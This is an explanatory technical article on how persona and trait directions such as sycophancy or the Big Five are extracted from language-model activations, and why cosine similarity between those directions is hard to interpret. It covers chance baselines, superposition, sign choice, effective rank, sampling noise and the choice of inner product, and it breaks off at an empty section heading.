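# Orthogonality of persona and trait directions in transformer residual streams

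## What persona and trait directions are, and how they are extracted

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and some character traits appear to correspond to particular directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers can use a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to measure how sycophantic the model's current state is, or push the state along that direction to get more sycophantic answers. They have extracted directions for hundreds of traits and roles, but disagree about how these directions lie relative to one another. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) appear as roughly orthogonal directions (at right angles to one another). *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that Bhandari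 and colleagues found that Big Five directions depend on one another.

### The residual stream and linear directions

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Leaving out normalisation, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write one layer as two additions:

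h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

A layer's activation vector is the vector at one token position after that layer. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

Layers read from the residual stream by linear projection and write to it by addition, so two components can use separate subspaces and never interact. What a component writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. Separate directions could therefore carry separate traits. But Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, so a model that stores more than d features must let some of them overlap.

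The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every feature is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a feature that fails the test is not one of the linear ones. The survey therefore recommends specifying a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset for each claim. By that standard, "sycophancy is a direction" is shorthand for something like "at layer 20 of this model, on answers to these prompts, a linear readout detects sycophancy".

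Trait directions have limited theoretical support, because the mathematical results that derive linear structure from how models are trained cover only the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one study that the survey cites, reading and steering traits such as sycophancy and hallucination worked best at layer 15 of 28.

### The persona-vector pipeline

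Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the most widely copied extraction method in 2025. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes it as taking a trait's name and a plain-language description and producing a vector. Chen and colleagues studied two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Feng and colleagues and Izawa and colleagues reuse the method and describe its steps.

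1. A strong language model reads the trait description and writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. The same model writes forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric. Twenty questions serve for extraction and twenty for later testing.
2. The model under study answers the twenty extraction questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 answers. One question for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
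3. A judge, usually the OpenAI model GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Answers that fail to do what their prompt asked, or that make no sense, drop out. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues here, sets the cut-off at 50 on both scales.
4. For each surviving answer, the researchers record the residual stream at every token of the response and average over the tokens. Each answer thereby becomes one vector per layer.
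5. They average these vectors within each group and subtract.

The last step is a difference in means:

v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | contrast)

The subtraction yields one vector for each layer, and the researchers then pick the layer where steering works best. Chen and colleagues searched every fourth layer and chose layer 20 for the Qwen model (16 for hallucination) and layer 16 for the Llama model. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two groups share, such as question topics and English grammar, but it leaves in any systematic difference between them, including those unrelated to the trait. If evil answers are also shorter or sound more theatrical, part of that difference ends up in v.

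Difference in means involves no training. The main alternative is to train a probe by fitting the weights of a regression or classifier to trait scores, as in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025).

The method fails if no responses showing the trait pass the judge's filter. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not extract an evil direction from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b because it refused whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left the trait-showing group empty. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model still worked in the original, so a failed extraction does not show that a model lacks the direction.

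### Steering

To test whether a direction influences behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a judge scored nervousness at 13 out of 100 without steering, 46 at α = 1, 97 at α = 2 and 7 at α = −1. Other traits changed little. "Dependable" started at 93.5, so it had little room to rise. "Self-interested" rose only from 8 to 21 at α = 2, and Feng and colleagues attribute this small rise to safety training.

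Values of α are hard to compare between studies because the size of the push also depends on the length of v. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) scale v to length one and multiply it by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so their coefficient is a fraction of the stream's typical size. Strong steering also damages the text. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapses sooner when a trait is amplified than when it is suppressed, and that scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, barely reflect the collapse. This makes side effects harder to measure, because a fall in another trait's score may only mean that the answers have stopped making sense.

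### Traits, personas and the choice of contrast

A trait direction separates text that shows a trait from text that shows its opposite or lacks it. A persona direction separates a whole character or role, such as a pirate or the default assistant, from others, and is extracted slightly differently. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three larger models play 275 roles, with five system prompts and 240 questions for each role. They computed each role vector by averaging activations over the answers in which the model actually played the role. Nothing is subtracted from this average, so it is informative about the role only when compared with other roles. For their main result, they subtracted the mean of all the fully played roles from the mean activation of the default assistant, which gave a persona direction they call the "Assistant Axis". They also ran the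 procedure separately on 240 traits.

The literature does not consistently use "persona" and "trait" in these senses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that recent work uses "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" interchangeably, and they call evil and humour personas. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses "trait-inducing" and "trait-inhibiting" prompts to extract "personas" such as a strategic planner. Chen and colleagues' persona vectors are trait directions, despite their name.

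Papers also differ in their contrasting text, which is a less visible source of confusion. *Persona Matters* uses negative prompts that elicit the trait's opposite. Zeng and colleagues describe their contrasting answers as not expressing the trait, and Izawa and colleagues call theirs "neutral", although their prompts are written to suppress the trait. All three methods descend from the same pipeline. Feng and colleagues extract a separate vector for each pole of each Big Five dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary".

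Some arithmetic shows why the choice matters. Write T, O and N for the mean activations on trait-showing, opposite and neutral text. Then

T − O = (T − N) + (N − O)

The vector from the opposite pole to the trait is the sum of two vectors, one from the opposite pole to neutral and one from neutral to the trait. If these two vectors are parallel, contrasting the trait with its opposite instead of with neutral changes only the length of the result. If they are not, the two methods give different directions under the same trait name. A shared neutral baseline can also make the directions for unrelated traits look alike. If any departure from the assistant's usual manner shifts the activations in some common way, that shift becomes part of every direction measured from neutral. A contrast between two poles cancels the shift to the extent that both poles share it.

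### Cosine similarity, and why orthogonality is attractive

The usual measure of how far two directions agree is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposites. Take a plane in which warmth is a = (1, 0) and agreeableness is b = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one and their dot product is 0.6, so the cosine is 0.6 and the angle about 53 degrees. Making b ten times longer changes nothing. Were agreeableness (0, 1) instead, the cosine would be 0. (In thousands of dimensions even random vectors come out close to 0, so a small cosine needs a yardstick.)

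Traits are easier to read, control and combine when the cosine between their directions is small. The simplest way to read a trait is to project the activation onto its direction. Suppose the unit directions for warmth (a) and agreeableness (b) have a cosine of 0.6. If an activation contains s units of a and t units of b, its projection onto a is s + 0.6t, so the warmth reading also depends on agreeableness. Similarly, adding α units of warmth raises the agreeableness reading by 0.6α. Researchers can combine traits by adding their vectors, as Feng and colleagues do with a weighted sum over the Big Five. If the vectors are orthogonal, each weight affects only its own trait's reading.

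### Three separate questions

Claims that traits are "independent" inside a model run together three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Are the directions geometrically orthogonal? This concerns the vectors alone, and cosines answer it.
2. Are their readings uncorrelated? This concerns a body of text, and whether the projections onto two directions rise and fall together across it.
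3. Are their effects independent? This concerns behaviour, and whether steering one trait leaves the scores for others where they were.

Orthogonal directions can give correlated readings. If a model's warm answers tend to be its agreeable ones, the two readings rise together even if the warmth direction is (1, 0) and the agreeableness direction is (0, 1), just as height and weight correlate when plotted on perpendicular axes. For directions a and b, the covariance of the readings is aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Orthogonality guarantees zero covariance only if the activations vary equally in every direction.

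Overlapping directions can still allow clean readings. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector by which a feature enters the activations from the vector that reads it out. It shows that a feature's readout must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' entry vectors, but need not be orthogonal to their readouts. In the example above, reading warmth with (1, −0.75) and agreeableness with (0, 1.25) recovers both amounts exactly, although the entry vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and the readouts have a cosine of −0.6. A cosine of 0.6 therefore prevents clean readings by plain projection, but other linear readouts can still provide them.

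A steering vector added at layer 20 passes through the remaining nonlinear layers before it affects the text that a judge scores. Two orthogonal vectors may therefore produce the same behaviour, and two overlapping ones may have little effect on each other if later layers ignore the component they share. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a model forms a linear representation and whether it uses it, and a successful probe shows only that it forms one. Feng and colleagues find a positive cosine between their "nervous" and "careless" vectors, yet maintain that the side effects of such overlaps stay predictable when the vectors are combined.

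## What a cosine between two directions can and cannot show

A cosine between two trait directions, whether 0.6 or 0.05, means little without a comparison. Some overlap occurs by chance, and the amount depends on the number of dimensions and how unevenly the activations fill them. Sampling noise shrinks cosines, shared extraction material can inflate them, and averaging over many pairs can hide individual cosines. The angle between two fixed directions also depends on the coordinates used to measure it.

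### How much overlap chance produces

Pick two directions at random in a space of d dimensions, and turn the axes so that one of them is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Each coordinate is also as likely to be negative as positive. The cosine of two random directions therefore has mean 0 and

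standard deviation = 1/√d

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 385 traits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in that space has a standard deviation of 0.017. The 385 traits form 73,920 pairs, and if their directions were random, the largest cosine among the pairs would be about 0.07 in absolute value.

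A cosine of 0.10 in this model is thus six standard deviations from zero, and random directions almost never produce it. The overlap is still small, since the angle is 84 degrees and only 1% of one vector's squared length (the squared cosine, 0.01) lies along the other. In a space this large, an overlap that is very unlikely to arise by chance can still be too small to matter much for reading or steering.

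The 1/√d rule assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is a poor assumption for a difference in means. Suppose a researcher divides a model's answers into two groups at random and subtracts the group averages. The result is pure sampling noise, but it points mostly along the directions in which the activations vary most. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the activations along their principal axes (perpendicular axes ordered by variance). Two such noise vectors have a cosine with

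standard deviation ≈ √(Σλ²) / Σλ

If all d variances are equal, this is again 1/√d. If 100 axes share all the variance equally, it is 0.10 regardless of how many dimensions the stream has, so a cosine of 0.10 is unremarkable.

Real activations vary more along some directions than others. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted 1,036 concept vectors from pairs of synthetic stories, one showing a concept and the other its antagonist. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the residual stream varies more from token to token along these vectors than along random ones. When they pushed the input of one early MLP along a random vector, the MLP's output typically cancelled about 34% of the push, compared with 19% for a concept vector. Gaussian vectors (vectors of independent random numbers) are therefore a poor stand-in for a trait direction that has no meaning.

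Shuffled labels give a better baseline. The researcher keeps the same answers, randomly reassigns the labels "trait" and "contrast" within each question, and repeats the subtraction many times. The cosines among the resulting vectors show how much overlap noise alone produces for this model, layer and text. A cosine outside that range needs a systematic cause, which may be something other than the trait.

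Random contrasts, which are real differences between texts unrelated to the traits in question, give a stricter baseline because it includes whatever any two contrasts have in common. Random sets of the concept vectors extracted by Scherbakov and colleagues have a mean cosine of about 0.07, while vectors in a family they call "warmth & care" average 0.65 in Qwen3-8B. A cosine of 0.07 between two traits would be more than four standard deviations from zero by the 1/√d rule, but it would equal the average for arbitrary concepts in this collection.

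Claims about a whole table of cosines can be tested with a different kind of shuffle. Geng and colleagues compared their table with one built from human ratings of fictional characters. They used the Pearson correlation across the 3,584 coordinates, which is the cosine after subtracting each vector's average coordinate; plain cosines gave similar results. To estimate chance agreement, they shuffled the trait labels on the rows and columns of the model's table and left its values unchanged. The correlations between the shuffled and human tables centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, while the real tables correlated at 0.765. This rules out chance as the explanation for the match, but it does not test whether any single cosine is larger than noise would make it.

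### Superposition makes small cosines the default

Small cosines are also what one should expect from a model that stores many features. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the idea of superposition, in which an activation is a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Each W is a feature's direction and each x is the strength of that feature in the current text. If the directions have length one, projecting h onto W₁ gives, apart from the constant,

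x₁ + x₂ cos(W₁, W₂) + x₃ cos(W₁, W₃) + …

Everything after x₁ is interference from other features. When there are more features than dimensions, some of these cosines must be nonzero, but they can all be small. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A model can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them.

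Interference grows with the number of features active at once. If k other features are active at strength 1 and their directions are random in d dimensions, the interference is typically about √(k/d). With 3,584 dimensions and 36 other active features, that is 0.10, which is small compared with a signal of 1. With 3,584 other active features, it would be as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works well when each piece of text involves only a few of the stored features.

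A space of 3,584 dimensions can hold 385 exactly orthogonal trait directions, and crowding by other features would add only small random overlaps. A cosine of 0.5 between two traits therefore needs another explanation, such as related meanings or shared extraction text. A cosine near zero is weak evidence that training has separated those two traits in particular, because most pairs of unrelated features would also have a cosine near zero. A finding that the Big Five are nearly orthogonal is more informative if the same method, in the same model, gives large cosines for traits that people consider related.

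### The sign of a direction is arbitrary

A trait direction runs from one pole to another, and researchers choose which pole to call positive. Geng and colleagues note that turning "warm–cold" into "cold–warm" reverses the direction's sign without changing the geometry. The reversal also changes the sign of every cosine between that direction and another, so the average cosine of a set of directions is an unreliable summary.

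Suppose n trait directions all lie on a single line, so that the model has only one axis for all of them, and half of them happen to point each way. Each direction has a cosine of 1 with n/2 − 1 others and −1 with n/2 others. These add up to −1, so the mean is

mean cosine = −1/(n − 1)

The mean cosine is −0.11 for 10 traits and −0.01 for 100 traits. A reader who saw only the mean would mistake 100 copies of one axis for 100 unrelated traits.

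The mean fails because it depends only on the vector sum of the set. For unit vectors,

‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖² = n + n(n − 1) × mean cosine

The left side cannot be negative, so −1/(n − 1) is the lowest mean pairwise cosine that n directions can have. They reach it whenever they sum to zero, whether they cancel along one line or spread out evenly in all directions.

The Big Five have a mild version of the problem, because neuroticism is named for its undesirable pole and the other four traits for their desirable ones. If all five lay on one line from good to bad, six pairs would have a cosine of 1 and four would have a cosine of −1. The mean would be 0.2, which could be mistaken for modest overlap.

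The root-mean-square (RMS) cosine is the square root of the average squared cosine over all distinct pairs. Because squaring removes the signs, it equals 1 when all the directions lie on one line, even if some point in opposite directions along it. For random directions in d dimensions it is 1/√d, so the chance baseline is slightly above zero.

RMS cosines also discard sign, so synonyms and opposites score alike. Sign matters for steering, because a push towards warmth raises the reading of a trait at cosine 0.6 and lowers that of a trait at −0.6. A signed mean can also be informative if all the pairs follow one rule, such as putting the desirable pole first, because a positive value then points to a shared component of desirability. Without such a rule, the mean depends on which pole of each pair is named first. The mean of 0.07 among random sets of concepts is signed, so it would fall towards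 zero if Scherbakov and colleagues reversed a random half of their pairs.

### Counting the dimensions that a set fills

An average also cannot distinguish a set with a few large overlaps from one with many moderate overlaps. Researchers therefore often look at the spectrum, which shows how the directions' length is spread across perpendicular axes. Geng and colleagues report that two axes account for 59% of the variance among their 385 directions. Participation ratio and effective rank each summarize the spectrum as a single effective number of dimensions.

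Put all the cosines into an n × n matrix C, with ones on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ give the squared length that the set has along each of its principal axes, and they add up to n. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The numerator is n². The sum of squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix equals the sum of its squared entries, so for unit vectors

PR = n² / Σcos²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each direction with itself. If every direction is orthogonal to every other, the sum is n and PR = n. If all lie on one line, the sum is n² and PR = 1. Writing q for the RMS cosine between distinct directions gives

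PR = n / (1 + (n − 1)q²)

Effective rank uses the same eigenvalues differently. Dividing each by n gives shares pₖ that add up to 1. Effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Effective rank also runs from 1 to n. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applies it to representations throughout training. The effective rank of activations describes how widely a model's states spread. It need not be similar to the effective rank of the cosine matrix, which describes how widely a chosen list of traits spreads.

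If every pair among five directions has a cosine of 0.1, the matrix of their cosines has one eigenvalue of 1.4 and four of 0.9. The largest eigenvalue's share of the total is 0.28, and the share is 0.18 for each of the other four. This gives an entropy of 1.591 and an effective rank of 4.91, or 98% of five. If all the cosines are 0.3, there is one eigenvalue of 2.2 and four of 0.7, and the effective rank falls only to 86% of five. That can sound close to full independence, even though every pair of trait directions overlaps, with an angle of 73 degrees between them.

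The same cosines give very different percentages in a larger set:

| Cosine of every pair | Effective rank, 5 directions | Participation ratio, 5 directions | Effective rank, 385 directions | Participation ratio, 385 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 96% | 75% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 74% | 31% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

In a large set, many small overlaps add up. If 385 directions all have a cosine of 0.1 with each other, their shared component has an eigenvalue of 39.4, while every other axis has 0.9. As the number of directions n grows, the participation ratio approaches a ceiling of 1/q², which is 100 dimensions for an RMS cosine of 0.1. Near that ceiling, adding traits hardly raises the participation ratio, so it keeps falling as a percentage of n. This percentage falls even for random directions. In 3,584 dimensions, it is 99.9% for five random directions and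 about 90% for 385.

Scores of 98% for the Big Five and 21% for several hundred traits may therefore reflect the same pairwise geometry. To compare sets of different sizes, researchers can use RMS cosines, or repeatedly draw five traits from the larger set and compute the score for each draw. They also need to use the same measure for both sets, since effective rank and participation ratio differ by more than a factor of three in the first row of the table.

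Principal component analysis (PCA) of the vectors raises two further problems. Raw difference vectors vary in length, and the longest dominate the spectrum unless the researcher first scales them all to length one. Standard PCA also subtracts the average vector, which depends on which pole of each direction counts as positive. Using the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix avoids both problems, because cosines don't depend on vector length and reversing a direction leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

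### Noise shrinks cosines and shared data can inflate them

Researchers estimate each trait direction from a finite number of answers. Write an extracted vector as a = α + e, where α is the vector that unlimited data would give and e is the sampling error, and write the vector for another trait as b = β + f. In many dimensions, independent errors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the true vectors. They therefore add almost nothing to the dot product:

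a · b ≈ α · β

But they do add to the lengths:

‖a‖² ≈ ‖α‖² + ‖e‖²

Estimation error lengthens the estimated vectors a and b without making them better aligned, so their cosine is closer to zero than the cosine of the true vectors α and β. For each estimate, let R be the share of its squared length that comes from the true vector, which for a is ‖α‖² / (‖α‖² + ‖e‖²), where e is the error. Then cos(a, b) ≈ cos(α, β) × √(R₁R₂).

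R looks unobservable, but a second extraction reveals it. If the researcher extracts the same trait again from an equal amount of fresh data, the two estimates share α and have independent errors. Their cosine is approximately ‖α‖² / (‖α‖² + ‖e‖²), which is R. Split-half agreement, written r, therefore supplies the missing quantity:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

Small samples make traits look closer to orthogonal than they are by lowering the observed cosine between their directions. If two traits have a true cosine of 0.6 and each direction has a split-half agreement of 0.5, the observed cosine is about 0.3. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted two vectors from eight stories per pole, each with a split-half agreement of only 0.39 to 0.47. At that level, a true cosine of 0.6 would appear as roughly 0.26.

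The formula holds for vectors built from as much data as each half. A vector from the full dataset is more reliable, because doubling the data halves the squared error, and its agreement with another full-size extraction would be

r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

A split-half agreement of 0.5 thus becomes 0.67 for the full vectors, and the observed cosine in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Dividing an observed cosine by √(r₁r₂) estimates the true cosine, but the correction is unstable when r is small and can produce values above 1.

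Noise also inflates estimates of how many independent dimensions a set of traits spans. Five directions with true cosines of 0.3 have an effective rank of 86% of the maximum. If noise halves those cosines to 0.15, the effective rank rises to 96%, and the traits seem more independent only because they were measured badly. High agreement between halves of the data does not guarantee a good direction either. If evil answers in both halves sound theatrical, the theatrical component repeats perfectly and raises r as if it were part of the trait.

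All of this assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent, and they are not if the directions share data. Suppose a researcher extracts warmth and honesty by subtracting the same sample of neutral answers from each:

warmth = T₁ − N

honesty = T₂ − N

When two trait vectors are computed by subtracting the same neutral average N, any sampling error in N enters both with the same sign. If the traits have no effect on the activations and the three averages have errors of equal size, the shared error accounts for half of each vector's squared length, and the expected cosine is 0.5. If one trait's answers are used as the contrast for the other, the shared error enters with opposite signs and the expected cosine is −0.5. More data reduces this effect, and using a separate neutral sample for each trait removes it.

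Systematic quirks of the extraction text do not shrink with more data. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote their stories in five languages and measured how each concept's vector in Mandarin differs from its vector in the other four. These differences are similar across concepts, with an average absolute cosine 10 to 15 times that of random directions. Their effect on cosines between concepts is small in this dataset because they are only 9–12% as long as the concept vectors. If two otherwise orthogonal vectors shared an extra component 12% as long as each vector, their cosine would rise to just 0.014. If the extra component were half as long as each vector, the cosine would rise to 0.2. Two unrelated traits could have a cosine that high if they were extracted with the same few questions, or with system prompts written in the same style.

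### The angle depends on the inner product

A cosine also depends on the choice of inner product, the rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors, and researchers seldom mention this choice. The usual inner product is aᵀb, but aᵀMb is equally valid for any symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Using aᵀMb is equivalent to multiplying both vectors by a matrix A with AᵀA = M and then computing the ordinary cosine.

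Take warmth as (1, 0) and agreeableness as (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6, and apply the map

(x, y) → (x − 0.75y, 1.25y)

Warmth stays at (1, 0) and agreeableness moves to (0, 1), so the cosine is now zero. The inverse map turns these orthogonal directions back into directions with a cosine of 0.6. Neither map changes the information. The new coordinates are the two clean readouts, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), that recovered the exact amounts of warmth and agreeableness from the overlapping vectors.

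For any set of linearly independent directions, some matrix A will make them orthogonal. Finding that traits are orthogonal "in a suitable space" is therefore uninformative unless the researchers have an independent reason for choosing that space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an exception with three concepts that can change independently but have to fit into a plane. No inner product makes all three orthogonal. The RMS cosine between the three directions is at least 0.5 under any inner product, and it equals 0.5 when their lines are 60 degrees apart.

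Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training leaves this choice open at a model's output. The model turns a context x into a final vector λ(x), and each word y has its own vector γ(y), called its unembedding. The probability of the next word follows from their dot product:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

Replacing every word vector γ with Aγ and every context vector λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ changes the cosines between the word vectors but leaves every probability the same, because the matrices cancel in the dot product. Training compares only the probabilities with the text, so it does not favor one set of cosines over another. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of transformation to place contexts and words in one shared space.

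To settle the choice, Park and colleagues start from meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English-or-French and male-or-female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes all separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the options without leaving a single answer, and they pick the simplest:

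M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using this M is called whitening, because in the new coordinates the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

They tested it on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, most of them grammatical or semantic word relations. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, with larger overlaps inside groups of related concepts, such as those about verbs or pairs of languages. They also converted concept directions into steering vectors for the final context vector. After "Long live the", steering from male to female replaced "king" with "queen" as the most likely next word, but did not change the model's preference between "king" and "King".

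Golechha and colleagues object that whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal. They reran the analysis from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park's group that covers more than 900 hierarchically related concepts. Categories of unrelated objects, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", showed the same orthogonality as real categories. So did categories in a model with random, untrained unembeddings. Words for joy had values scattered around zero on the sadness axis, where opposites should be negative. This happens partly because the space has many dimensions and partly because whitening pushes the word vectors as far apart as the space allows. If a model had no more words than dimensions, whitening would make all its word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented classification would pass the test.

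Because of this objection, near-orthogonality cannot count as evidence that a model has organised its concepts. But the objection does not explain why related concepts still overlap after whitening, or why steering gender does not change capitalisation, and the case for the causal inner product rests more on these results. The causal inner product is also hard to apply to traits. It needs concepts that single words can distinguish, and Golechha and colleagues say it is unclear how to define sycophancy that way. Researchers also extract trait directions from the activations of intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues leave to future work.

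The ordinary cosine is better justified in those layers. Yao and colleagues argue that a geometric quantity is a property of the function a model computes only if it stays the same under every change to the weights that preserves that function. Cosines stay the same under rotations and uniform scaling but not under general linear maps. Inside an attention layer, a general linear map can transform the query and key vectors without changing the function, so cosines between them fail this test. These changes do not affect the residual stream. Most current models also divide the stream by its overall size before each layer uses it. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve that operation, so a general change of coordinates in the stream would alter what the model computes.

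A comparison between a trained probe and a steering vector depends more on the coordinates because the two transform differently. Under a change of coordinates A, a steering vector v becomes Av and a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, as Yao and colleagues explain. In the example above, the cosine between the warmth vector (1, 0) and its clean readout (1, −0.75) is 0.8. After the change of coordinates, both are (1, 0) and the cosine is 1, while the reading, wᵀv, is 1 before and after. A cosine below 1 between a probe and a steering vector for the same trait therefore does not show that they concern different features.

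The choice of inner product also explains how directions with an ordinary cosine of zero can give correlated readings. If M is the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, the cosine formula becomes

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

which is exactly the correlation between the two traits' readings across a body of text.

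## Whether the same trait yields the same direction twice

A cosine of 0.3 between the warmth and honesty directions is informative if two separate extractions of warmth have a cosine of 0.99 with each other. If they have a cosine of only 0.4, the true overlap between warmth and honesty may be much larger than 0.3. Researchers can repeat an extraction with new text of the same kind, or change the writer, the language, the characters or the method. With enough text of the same kind, the two vectors point in almost the same direction. Changing the source of the text changes the direction more. Steering experiments cannot show which version is correct, because quite different vectors can change behaviour in the same way.

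### How much text a stable direction needs

The largest test uses the synthetic stories from which Scherbakov and colleagues built 1,036 concept vectors. For each pair of stories, a language model generates a setup and then writes both stories from it, keeping the characters and events the same. Five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two generator models give 1,000 stories per pole, or about two million across all the concepts. The researchers ran the stories through models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They averaged the residual stream over each story, leaving out its first 50 tokens, and took the difference between the two poles' means.

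They then built vectors from smaller samples and checked whether each vector separated stories not used to build it, and whether it pointed the same way as a vector from another sample. They measured separation by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen concept story scores higher on the vector than a randomly chosen antagonist story. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

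The ranges below cover the three model families. The last column applies the noise formula to two traits whose true cosine is 0.6.

| Stories per pole | Median AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between two vectors for one concept | How a true cosine of 0.6 would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.26 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.55 |
| 250 | – | 0.988–0.990 | 0.59 |
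| 500 | – | 0.994–0.995 | 0.60 |

Eight stories per pole are enough to build a useful classifier but far too few to measure an angle. Suppose two independent estimates of a trait direction have a cosine of 0.43. Their errors point in unrelated directions, so each estimate has a cosine of about √0.43, or 0.66, with the direction that unlimited text would give. The gap between the two poles along an estimated direction is then about two-thirds as wide as along the true one, which is still enough to sort most stories. A study that checks its trait vectors only by how well they classify text could therefore report traits as nearly orthogonal when they overlap substantially.

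Part of the improvement down the table comes from better-matched stories. For the samples of 8 and 128, Scherbakov and colleagues drew the two poles independently. For the samples of 250 and 500, they kept each story with its partner, so the subtraction cancels the premise that the partners share. If errors average out in the usual way, agreement after n stories per pole is

r = n / (n + k)

where k is the number of stories at which signal and noise have equal squared length. The first two rows fit k ≈ 11 and the last two fit k ≈ 3. By this estimate, matching the stories is worth about as much as collecting four times as many.

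The noise also differs between traits. Truthfulness versus lying, egoism versus altruism, and loyalty versus betrayal are among the slowest 5% of concepts to stabilise in all three models. Their poles use similar words, and Scherbakov and colleagues found that such concepts generally need more stories. The noise correction therefore needs a separate agreement figure for each trait.

Directions from ordinary evaluation questions seem to need a similar amount of data. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors from Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For most sets, a vector from 100 samples had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector from 500, and a vector from 150 samples had a cosine above 0.95. Two separate 100-sample vectors would have a lower cosine with each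 other, because the reference contains less error than a 100-sample vector. The persona-vector pipeline draws its 100 or fewer answers per pole from only twenty questions, so they probably determine a direction less precisely than 100 unrelated samples would.

### How far a change of text turns the direction

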